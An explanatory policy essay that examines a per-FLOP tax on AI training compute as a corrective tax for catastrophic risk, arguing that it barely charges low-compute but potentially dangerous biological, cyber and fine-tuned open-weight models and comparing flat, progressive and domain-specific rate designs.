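# Low-compute, high-risk AI models and the limits of a training-compute tax

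## How a training-compute tax works and which dangerous models it barely charges

A training-compute tax would charge developers of artificial intelligence (AI) a fixed amount for each arithmetic operation their computers carry out while training a model. People who propose such a tax on safety grounds want developers to pay for the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus, a very large cyberattack or the loss of human control over AI. The tax would fall heavily on the most capable general-purpose models, which take enormous amounts of arithmetic to train. But developers of some models that could help cause great harm would owe almost nothing, because those models take very little arithmetic to train.

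### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second, which often appears beside training compute, measures how fast a chip performs these operations.

For a language model the total follows closely from two numbers. One is the count of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. The other is the count of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data on which the model trains. The rule of thumb is:

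training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. The rule is good enough for a tax estimate, but it has exceptions. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so only that fraction counts. Models that predict the shapes of proteins may run the same parameters many times over a single example, in which case the rule gives a figure that is far too low.

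In such cases, one can instead estimate compute from the number of chips, how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) does this for RoseTTAFold, a widely used open model that predicts protein structures and was trained on eight chips for four weeks. The paper assumes that the chips ran at 62% of full speed and estimates that training took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP.

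Writers use "compute tax" to mean taxes on chips, on data centres or on running finished models. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an economist's attack on all such taxes, distinguishes taxes on the stock of chips from the others. Here the term means a charge per FLOP of training compute.

### Why tax FLOP at all

The economic case rests on the idea of a corrective tax, set equal to the harm that an activity does to others. It is also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920. A factory that pays for its coal and workers but not for the damage its smoke does to neighbours will produce more smoke than it would if the damage were its own. Economists call such uncompensated damage an externality. A tax equal to the damage from each further unit of smoke makes the factory pay for that damage, and the factory can then decide whether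 to reduce output, switch to a cleaner process or raise its prices.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, counts catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with about as much compute as the largest of its time. Its developer keeps the profits, while everyone, including people not yet born, bears a small chance of an enormous loss that the developer's accounts don't reflect.

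A tax office cannot measure the chance either. Faivre and Cen describe the probabilities and the expected harm as inherently speculative. A corrective tax therefore needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm. Training compute, measured in FLOP, has considerable advantages as a proxy. It has tracked the performance of language models, and as Moulange and colleagues note, the largest runs need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can assemble, so the taxpayers are easy to find. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) rates a FLOP tax high on both auditability and the risk of discouraging innovation, although the tax it considers is on the use of models.

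Faivre and Cen suggest taxing close to the consumer when harm grows with use, and further up the supply chain when the harm is hard to reverse. Catastrophic risk seems to fit the second case, since a charge on each query to a finished model comes too late if someone has already copied it.

A proxy must rise and fall with the harm it stands for. Faivre and Cen use the example of water. A gallon drawn in a dry region does more damage than a gallon drawn where water is plentiful, so a uniform tax per gallon undercharges in dry regions and overcharges in wet ones. A tax per FLOP has the same defect, possibly in a much worse form. Ten FLOP spent on a customer-service model and ten spent on a model of viral genomes cost the same to run and would be taxed the same.

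Training compute also becomes a weaker proxy for danger over time. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient. They worry about lost revenue. For a safety tax, the arguably more serious problem is that developers will need fewer FLOP to reach the same dangerous ability, so they will pay less tax for it each year unless the rate rises to match.

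### What lawmakers are actually proposing

Very little of the current debate on AI taxes is about catastrophe. In May 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reported that nobody had yet formally introduced an AI tax bill in the US Congress. That changed over the summer. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes several of the plans that followed:

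- Senator Ron Wyden's draft would end federal tax breaks for data centres and tax the gross receipts of their operators.
- Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity at data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year.
- Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax the tokens that AI models process, at a rate tied to the unemployment rate.
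- Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would create a public wealth fund out of the AI companies.

The stated purposes of these proposals are jobs, money and the local effects of data centres. Revenue from Casar's bill would pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The Sanders bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and pay the public a yearly dividend (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*). Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel list only job loss, energy use and environmental damage as specific harms that a new tax might address. Wyden announced further plans in October, mainly about wage security, as the title of the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) indicates.

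*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) is the widest catalogue of AI taxes. It includes taxes on data-centre water, imported chips, cloud computing, robotaxis and layoffs, but no tax on training compute.

One reason for the omission comes from public finance. Economists who want revenue generally prefer to tax consumption rather than investment, and training a model is an investment. Brookings' *Future tax policy*, which draws on a working paper by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, therefore separates final AI services from productive capital. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens only at final consumption for the same reason. Someone who wants to correct a danger that arises in training would rather tax the investment, because the purpose is to discourage some of it.

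Opponents also argue on economic grounds. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, drive investment abroad and do little for either the tax base or the unemployed. The objection about investment abroad also applies to a safety tax, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it is trained in another country. The other objections mostly don't affect the safety case. Even proposals that use FLOP as a base tend to have aims other than safety. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) consider FLOP per company as a possible base, but they aim to reward efficiency and reduce environmental harm.

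A few writers do base their proposals on catastrophic risk. The blog post *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* comes closest to the tax under discussion. It argues for taxing training runs at a rate that rises faster than their size, on the grounds that the greatest danger lies in scale, and it counts the likely shift towards "less dangerous smaller models" as a benefit. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax training data to slow progress towards general AI without burdening models that pose no such risk; a commenter objected that risk is not proportional to the amount taxed. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) combines limits on the compute available for AI research with a tax on deployment that depends on what a model can do. These are all blog or forum posts, far from legislation. The first proposal depends heavily on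 the idea that smaller models are safer, which is also the idea most open to doubt.

### Three kinds of low-compute model

The clearest case is biological models, which are AI models trained mainly on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. Moulange and colleagues, who call them biological design tools, explain that a model that speeds up vaccine design may also speed up work on a pathogen, and might help someone design material that evades the screening of DNA orders. The best of these models needed orders of magnitude less compute than the best language models. Many academic and start-up labs around the world built them, often making the code and parameters freely available. However, when Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023, there was no public record of anyone using these tools to cause harm, and they expected the risk to come first from well-equipped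 groups, such as state weapons programmes.

Narrow cyber models are trained or adapted mainly to find or exploit weaknesses in software. They do not need a frontier model's broad knowledge, and a developer may build one from a fairly small general model.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user can change its behaviour for a tiny fraction of the original cost by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The resulting derivative keeps nearly all the ability that the first developer paid for. Under a training-compute tax, the person who makes the last and possibly most dangerous change pays only for the compute used in that change, if anything. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model should count as a developer, and whether the answer should depend on the weights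 being open, but they leave both questions unsettled. They also warn that taxing every form of training could discourage the useful adaptation that almost every company building on AI has to do.

### What each model would owe

Take a rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP. The figure is purely illustrative; no legislature has proposed it.

The frontier model's tax bill below is based on a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it has found that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 probably use somewhat more than 10^27 FLOP, and the bill is on the low side.

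Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, is large for a biological model. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. By the rule of thumb, its training compute was about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion). RoseTTAFold used about 6,000 times less training compute, far below the 10^23 FLOP reporting threshold that the 2023 US executive order on AI set for biological models.

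The two remaining rows are invented examples to show scale. One is an 8-billion-parameter cyber model trained on 100 billion tokens. The other is a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model that somebody fine-tunes on 1 billion tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tax at $1 per 10^18 FLOP | Compute cost on recent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (assumed run) | 10^27 | $1 billion | $1.4 billion |
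| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | $2.2 million | $3.1 million |
| Small cyber model (invented) | 4.8 × 10^21 | $4,800 | $6,700 |
| Fine-tuned derivative (invented) | 4.2 × 10^20 | $420 | $580 |
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^20 | at most $370 | at most $510 |

The last column assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. That chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^18 FLOP cost about $1.40. The tax is therefore heavy, at roughly 72% of the cost of compute in every row.

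The tax is the same share of compute cost for a training run of any size, because both the tax and the compute cost are proportional to the number of FLOP. The share does vary with the price a developer pays per FLOP. RoseTTAFold's actual training would have cost about $10,000 at the cloud prices that Moulange and colleagues found in 2023, because its chips were an older type that cost some twenty times more per FLOP than the chip assumed here. A $370 tax is less than 4% of that. A university lab on old hardware would therefore pay a smaller share than a company with the newest chips, but the same lab would face a tax of 72% of its compute cost if it rented newer machines.

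A flat compute tax does not favour small models, because it charges the same rate per FLOP for models of every size. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* recommends a tax that rises faster than model size, which would give small models a lower rate.

### Where the gap lies

The tax on a small model can be far less than its expected harm, meaning the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that $1 billion is the right charge for the frontier run, and that releasing a small biological model adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that costs the world $10 trillion. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the true ones. The expected harm from the small model is $10 million. If training it took as much compute as Evo 2, its developer would pay a little over a fifth of that sum. If it took as much as RoseTTAFold, the developer would pay $370, or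 about one part in 27,000.

Raising the rate for everyone does not help. To collect $10 million from a model the size of RoseTTAFold, the government would have to charge about $27,000 per 10^18 FLOP, and the frontier developer would owe $27 trillion. No single rate can fit both models because their ratios of harm to compute differ so much.

The tax can also overcharge. Most small biological models are probably harmless, and $370 is, if anything, slightly too much to charge for a harmless one. A very large model of something harmless would owe a large tax. RoseTTAFold appears in the table because its compute is on record, and its inclusion is not evidence that it is dangerous. The case for worrying about the gap depends on whether many small models carry an expected harm anywhere near $10 million, which is an empirical question.

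A bill of a few hundred dollars is also too small to change anyone's behaviour. Corrective taxes work by giving people a reason to do less of something harmful or do it more safely, but a compute tax rewards only using fewer FLOP. A lab that left dangerous data out of its training set, or kept its model's parameters private, would save nothing unless it also used less compute. At the frontier, the tax might push some development towards cheaper, more specialised models. Faivre and Cen count this shift as a success only if it lowers overall harm rather than just moving it outside the tax base.

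They suggest taxing excess or windfall profits to address the risks of large models, including biological ones. They regard cutoffs based on training compute as brittle, since companies will restructure to stay just below them. This criticism applies to any scheme with a threshold, but not to a flat charge per FLOP. A profits tax would do even less than a compute tax to address small models, because a university lab that gives its model away has no profits to tax.

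A government could respond to this gap in broadly five ways. It could accept the gap, on the view that most of the catastrophic risk sits at the frontier and a tax that covers most of the risk is worth having. It could keep the tax but set a differentiated rate, charging far more for a FLOP used to train a model of viruses than for one used on ordinary text. It could charge developers that publish open-weight models for what others may later do with them. It could add a de minimis exemption for developers below a set size, since bills of a few hundred dollars do nothing for safety. Or it could decide that a tax is the wrong instrument for these models and rely on measures such as those Moulange and colleagues favour, including screening DNA orders and controlling who may use the most dangerous tools.

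## The case for taxing frontier compute and accepting the gap

People who would accept the gap think that no single policy covers every risk from AI, that a tax on the largest training runs would cover much of the catastrophic risk, and that other policies can deal with small models. They favor taxing compute because it is measurable, concentrated in a few companies and linked to general ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments might pause AI development, calls compute thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk".

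The most detailed defence of compute as a measure concerns thresholds, the levels of training compute above which a developer takes on extra legal duties. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and that whoever supplies the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. A developer might adjust a model's score on a test to escape regulation, but it can't easily cut compute without making the model worse. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds for this last reason.

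Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but each of these links is loose. They therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. Regulators would look closely at any model above the threshold, and test results would determine what its developer must do. They think a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, while heavier duties should wait for a better measure.

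A compute tax fits that advice badly. At the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, it adds 72% to the cost of compute on recent chips, and later testing of the model cannot lower the bill. The EU's AI Act lets a developer above its threshold show that a model poses no systemic risk. A tax could offer a refund on the same basis, but the government would then need expert testers, which a simple charge per FLOP does not require. The remaining defense of the plain tax is more modest. Faivre and Cen argue of proxies in general that a uniform rate may be the second-best option where the true harm varies and is hard to observe.

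### An early statement of the gap

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued for governing AI through compute but also described the gap. Their example was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, which beat human performance with fewer than 10^23 training operations, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total. If models that small could do serious harm, they wrote, compute governance might fail to stop them, or might burden harmless work. They concluded that compute governance suits risks from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models" and that small models "will require other policy approaches". They also noted that cheap fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of an open-weight model.

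The gap was partly deliberate. Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing from compute controls because controlling it would threaten privacy and concentrate power.

Some of their assumptions have held up better than others. They expected the most capable models to come from a few developers for as long as scaling kept improving models. Since then, the largest training runs have grown from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 to probably more than 10^27, which very few companies can afford.

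The link between training compute and ability has weakened. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, says the reasons include that models now do much more computation while answering and that developers train them partly on data generated by other models. The study recommends using thresholds to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. The weaker link is still good enough for a regulator who only wants a list of the top models, but a tax per FLOP needs harm to rise roughly in step with compute.

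The amount of compute that only large companies can afford has also risen. Sastry and colleagues wrote that no university lab or start-up would work at 10^26 FLOP. At the chip prices used earlier, such a run costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained in October 2026 that a draft safety bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A flat tax has no such threshold, but tax authorities would have to audit more and more taxpayers.

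Accepting the gap is reasonable only if someone else is working on it. Sastry and colleagues could cite the 2023 US executive order, which set a much lower reporting threshold for biological models, as one of the "other policy approaches". But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, recounts that Trump revoked the order on taking office.

### Does most of the expected harm come from frontier models?

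A tax that misses some harmful models may still be worthwhile if general models account for nearly all the expected harm. Faivre and Cen attribute some of the greatest risks, including biological ones, to large models with both helpful and harmful uses. Heim and Koessler add that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so more is at stake when it fails. The argument is most convincing for loss of control, because a model that only predicts protein shapes has no way to plan or act in the world. It is much less clear how the risk of pandemics and cyberattacks is divided between large and small models, and nobody has measured it.

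Even if frontier models account for nearly all of the expected harm, accepting the gap is justified only if reaching small models would cost more than it saves. If AI causes an expected loss of $20 billion a year and frontier models account for 95% of it, small models still account for $1 billion a year. A policy that removed half of that loss for $50 million would be well worth the money.

A better version of the argument is that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the largest models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that careful development at the frontier gives society time to understand these abilities and build defences before they spread. That time is short because algorithms keep improving. The article cites estimates that the improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for a given ability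 falls tenfold in about two and a half years, and so does the tax on it at a fixed rate.

Sastry and colleagues recognised that much depends on whether a model's relative or absolute ability matters more. An attacker's cyber model becomes somewhat less effective as defenders get better models. The ability to design a pathogen stays dangerous however good the newest models are, unless somebody has used the time to prepare vaccines, detection and screening. The argument from time is therefore probably weaker for biology, where small models are also more worrying.

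### Small tools and the large models that operate them

Many specialised tools are hard to use. Someone without training may not understand the sequence a biological model outputs, but a capable general model could choose the tool, run it and interpret the result. Researchers have begun to test language-model agents in this role. If small tools are dangerous mainly when a capable general model operates them, a tax on frontier models also addresses part of the risk from those tools.

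However, the operator need not be a frontier model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation transfers performance from a larger model to smaller ones, so the skill of operating a tool can spread without another huge training run. The tax also falls only on training, so once a suitable operator exists, using it with a dangerous tool incurs no further tax.

Taxing frontier compute also doesn't correct the incentives of developers who build low-compute tools. Suppose that a general model and a biological tool together add a one-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic, and that neither adds any risk alone. The expected harm is $100 million, and withholding either one would prevent all of it. Adding $100 million to the frontier developer's tax gives that developer the right incentive. But the tool's developer still pays almost nothing, although it may be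 able to prevent the same harm at far lower cost, perhaps by leaving a few datasets out of training.

### Spending the revenue on defences

A tax on large runs could pay for protection against small models. At the illustrative rate, the tax on a single frontier run would raise $1 billion. By comparison, Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in fiscal year 2026, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office.

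Unlike a tax on developers, defences work no matter who built the model. A company that screens DNA orders well can stop a dangerous order whether the design came from a taxed model, a foreign one or one downloaded years ago. A software patch likewise blocks an attack regardless of which model was used.

Faivre and Cen warn that the tax revenue can end up in unrelated spending unless the law earmarks it. An article in IPS Journal names precedents for earmarking, such as the US gasoline tax that funds highways, and lists AI-safety research among the possible uses of an AI tax. But even earmarked money may replace funds that the legislature would have provided anyway.

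If screening and patching are worth $1 billion, they are also worth paying for out of income tax, so the argument supports the spending more than it supports a compute tax. The compute tax's added benefit is political, because it offers a source of money and puts the cost on the industry that creates much of the need. That could matter a good deal, given how little governments now spend. Revenue would fall if the tax succeeded in shrinking the largest training runs, but that is a distant concern while those runs are growing so fast.

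### Would the tax push developers towards small models?

The most serious reply to all three arguments is that a tax on large runs may increase the risk from models it doesn't cover. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay, makes a related point about regulation by contrasting compute with bank size. Banks generally want to grow, so rules based on size work against what they want. Developers already want to cut their compute costs, and any burden on compute gives them another reason to do so. Sastry and colleagues accept that extra scrutiny of large runs could encourage research into doing more with less compute, but they think the incentives for it are already very strong.

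The invented figures from the previous section put the expected harm at $1 billion for a frontier run and $10 million for a dangerous small biological model. If the tax led a company to cancel one frontier run, it would take a hundred new dangerous small models to offset the benefit, or ten thousand new small models if only one in a hundred were that dangerous. A shift that large seems unlikely, since general assistants and protein models serve different customers, and a company that gives up on one has little reason to start on the other. But the number needed is very sensitive to the guess about harm, and would fall to two dangerous models if each carried an expected harm of $500 million.

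The shift could also barely show up in compute statistics. A hundred models the size of RoseTTAFold, the protein model trained on eight chips, would together use less than 0.004% of the compute in the cancelled run. To detect substitution, a government would have to count models and find out what they do.

A more likely response is to build a general model with similar abilities using less training compute. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending more computation on each answer. The suggested move from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP saves about $139 million in training costs without a tax, and about $238 million with one. The developer must weigh that saving against the extra cost of running the smaller model, so the tax changes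 the decision only if the extra cost lies between those two figures.

The tax does no good when applied to developers in that range, because their models stay about as dangerous as before and the government collects $1 million instead of $100 million. Even replacing each large model with only one smaller model matters here, because small size no longer means low ability. Taxing the running of models as well would make the tax harder to avoid this way, but *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* objects that such a tax falls mostly on everyday uses with little added risk.

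### A progressive tax under a cap

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes one of the more concrete designs. It would tax and cap research compute, which is all the compute a company uses for research and development, including experiments, failed runs and the final training run. An estimate for one lab in one year put the final run at about a tenth of the total. Each company would have a hard annual cap on research compute. Below the cap, it would pay no tax up to a set level, then a rate that rises with the amount used. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. Companies could get a higher research cap if their safety case, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress, were approved.

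The post relies mainly on the caps to prevent catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and uses the tax for harms that grow more smoothly and give society time to adapt. It argues that a cap suits a danger that appears suddenly at some level of ability, and that a tax slows companies less when they become willing to pay more for compute.

A comparable plan suggests that governments could measure research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job. In their example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

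The table applies an invented tax schedule to three developers, assuming that each uses ten times as much compute for research as for its final training run. The first 10^26 FLOP a year are free, the next 9 × 10^26 FLOP cost $0.20 per 10^18 FLOP, and everything above that costs $1 per 10^18 FLOP, up to a cap of 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

| Developer of | Research compute in a year (FLOP) | Flat tax at $1 per 10^18 | Progressive tax |
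|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (assumed run) | 10^28 | $10 billion | $9.18 billion |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | $22 million | $0 |
| RoseTTAFold | at most 3.7 × 10^21 | at most $3,700 | $0 |

The progressive tax collects nearly as much from the frontier company and nothing from the other two. The developer of Evo 2, the large DNA model, could more than quadruple its research compute before owing anything. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* considers the free allowance an advantage because it protects small developers, and regards tools like AlphaFold as useful and not very risky. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a small scale would also pay nothing.

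The design could still narrow the gap indirectly. Much of the research that lets small runs match large ones happens at the biggest companies, and limiting their experiments would slow that research. But improvements also spread through published papers, and the post concedes that limits on each company would hold back the leaders while others caught up.

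## The case for different rates by domain or training data

A tax that exempts small training runs is based on the assumption that most of them are harmless. People who doubt this could keep the charge per FLOP but raise the rate for the kinds of model that worry them most, based on a model's domain, such as biology, or on the data used to train it. Either version is harder to administer than a single rate, so it is worth adopting only if it works considerably better.

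### The best single rate

A government that must charge everyone the same rate can still choose that rate well. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out how to do so for congested facilities, such as busy roads, whose users cause different amounts of harm but pay the same charge. The best single charge is a weighted average of the harms, with more weight on users who cut back more when the price rises:

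best single rate = sum of (harm × response) ÷ sum of responses

Harm is the damage from one more unit of an activity. Response is the number of units people give up for each dollar added to the charge.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the government raises the charge slightly. Each unit people give up spares others its harm. But the person giving it up was willing to pay the cost of production plus the existing charge, so society also loses a net benefit equal to that charge. The overall gain is the harm minus the charge, which is positive for very harmful activities and negative for mild ones. At the best rate, these gains and losses cancel out. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of MIT teaching notes, explains the weights using cars. If a higher toll mainly takes clean cars off the road, the toll does less good and should be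 lower.

Now suppose that 10^18 FLOP spent on general models do $2 of expected harm, and that the same amount spent on biological models does $1,000. Suppose also that the responses are 9 for general models and 0.001 for biological ones, on a common scale. (All these numbers are invented.) The biological response is tiny mainly because biology labs use so little compute that they have little to cut. The best single rate per 10^18 FLOP is then:

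(2 × 9 + 1,000 × 0.001) ÷ (9 + 0.001) = 19 ÷ 9.001 ≈ $2.11

General models pay 11 cents too much, and biological models pay about 470 times too little.

Whether this matters depends heavily on the harm per FLOP in biology. The table varies that number, keeps the others fixed, and assumes that the responses stay the same as the rate rises. The last column gives the benefit of the best single rate as a share of the benefit from charging each kind of model for its own harm, both measured against no tax.

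| Harm per 10^18 FLOP in biology | Best single rate | Share of the possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2.00 | 99% |
| $100 | $2.01 | 79% |
| $1,000 | $2.11 | 4% |

A single tax rate works well if a FLOP in biology is ten times as harmful as a FLOP elsewhere, because biology uses so few FLOPs. If it is 500 times as harmful, almost all of the possible benefit comes from taxing biology separately, even though the best single rate hardly changes. But if labs would train the same models at any tax rate, a separate rate would only raise money.

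Diamond's formula holds when demand depends only on price. On a crowded road, demand also depends on how many other people are driving, and Diamond found that the charge should be lower if the most harmful users care little about price but a lot about congestion. Struyven works through a case with two drivers in which the best toll is zero, although each driver harms the other. A toll would push one driver off the road, and the other would drive more because the road was emptier. Similarly, if a tax led frontier companies to rent fewer chips, biology labs that had been short of chips might train more models, and a rate of $2.11 would do little to stop the labs.

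### How much a tax on a proxy can achieve

With more than two kinds of model, a single measure of how well FLOP predict harm would be useful. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2020) provides one. A researcher fits a straight line that predicts each taxed product's harm from a proxy, such as FLOP. The line's R² is the share of the variation in harm that it explains, which ranges from 0 if the proxy is no help to 1 if it predicts harm perfectly.

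Jacobsen and colleagues prove that R² is also the share of the possible welfare gain that the best tax on the proxy captures, under three assumptions:

- The harm from one unit of each product does not change with the tax.
- Purchases respond to taxes in a straight line over the relevant range.
- The tax's errors are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to price, and products that are close substitutes do not tend to have similar errors.

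Under these assumptions, the loss from charging a product the wrong tax grows with the square of the error. The tax with the smallest total loss is therefore the line with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is the line an ordinary regression finds.

Jacobsen and colleagues' main example is US fuel-economy standards, which act like a tax on the fuel a car burns per mile. A car's lifetime emissions also depend on how far it is driven before it is scrapped, which varies a lot between models. Fuel use per mile therefore explains only part of the variation in lifetime emissions (R² = 0.29), and they conclude that the standards capture only a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also accounted for distance driven. By contrast, standards based on an older, less accurate fuel test would still capture more than 95% of the gain from using the newer test. Leaving an important factor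 out of a proxy may therefore do more harm than measuring the proxy imprecisely. For biological models, training data could be the important factor that a tax on compute alone leaves out.

Nobody can run this regression for AI models because reliable estimates of their expected harms don't exist. Even with good estimates, a high R² could be misleading. Suppose there is one frontier model with an expected harm of $1 billion and ten small biological models, each trained with as much compute as RoseTTAFold. One of the ten has an expected harm of $10 million and the other nine are harmless. The R² between FLOP and harm across all eleven models is 0.9999, even though FLOP explains none of the variation in harm among the ten small models, which all use the same amount.

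R² measures the improvement over taxing every product equally, at the average harm. In this example, each model would owe $92 million, including the nine harmless ones. Almost any tax linked to FLOP would be much better. The third assumption also fails badly here, because a bill that a frontier company would barely notice could make a university lab give up. When responses differ, Jacobsen and colleagues would weight each product by its response, which would give the small models far more influence on the result.

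The best line also doesn't have to start at zero. In the example, the tax on each model along this line would be about $1 million plus roughly $1 per 10^18 FLOP. A plain compute tax has no fixed charge, so it may capture less of the gain than the R² suggests.

### A separate rate for biology

Dividing models by domain has a precedent. The 2023 US executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

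Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only one model above the lower threshold, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which was trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers worked at Tsinghua University and a Chinese biotech company, so a US tax would probably not have reached them. Other leading biological models used around 10^22 FLOP, and more than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute in the field had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so many more models would soon have crossed the threshold.

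The government had little chance to try the idea before President Trump revoked the order. The detailed reporting rules that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) covered only the 10^26 threshold and left biological models to "a separate survey".

A tax could use the order's ratio and charge $1,000 per 10^18 FLOP for biological models and $1 for all others. The tax on xTrimoPGLM-100B would be $600 million, although its training compute would cost only about $830,000 at the chip prices used earlier. The tax would be $2.2 billion for Evo 2 and at most $370,000 for RoseTTAFold. If each of these models carried the $10 million of expected harm assumed earlier, the tax would be about 220 times too high for Evo 2 and about 27 times too low for RoseTTAFold.

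That sort of error does much less harm in a reporting threshold than in a tax rate. An unnecessary report takes some of a developer's staff time, but an unnecessary bill of $2.2 billion ends the project. Even for thresholds, Heim and Koessler are unsure that the approach suits biology. They say a threshold for a particular domain makes sense only if risk in that domain rises strongly with compute and few enough developers exceed the threshold for a regulator to handle. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold 2 may not meet either condition. Researchers know little about how these tools improve with scale, and data quality matters much more than it does for general models. The tools also need so little compute that a great many labs could build one above any useful threshold. Heim and Koessler think thresholds could make more sense for large language models trained on biological sequences, but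 there is little evidence on how those models scale either.

The word "primarily" causes another problem. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still meet neither threshold, because most of its data would be ordinary text. Under a tax with two rates, its developer would pay the low rate on all of the training, even without trying to avoid the tax. Some developers would no doubt adjust their data deliberately to get the low rate.

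### Rates based on training data

A tax with rates based on data type could charge for the biological part of a mixed model's training data and leave the rest untaxed. Under the 2023 forum proposal to tax training data, the tax is a model's parameters multiplied by the bytes of data used to train it and by a rate for that type of data, minus an allowance. Since training compute also depends on parameters times tokens, this is very nearly a compute tax with a different rate for each kind of data. Anyone who continues training an existing model pays only for the data they add.

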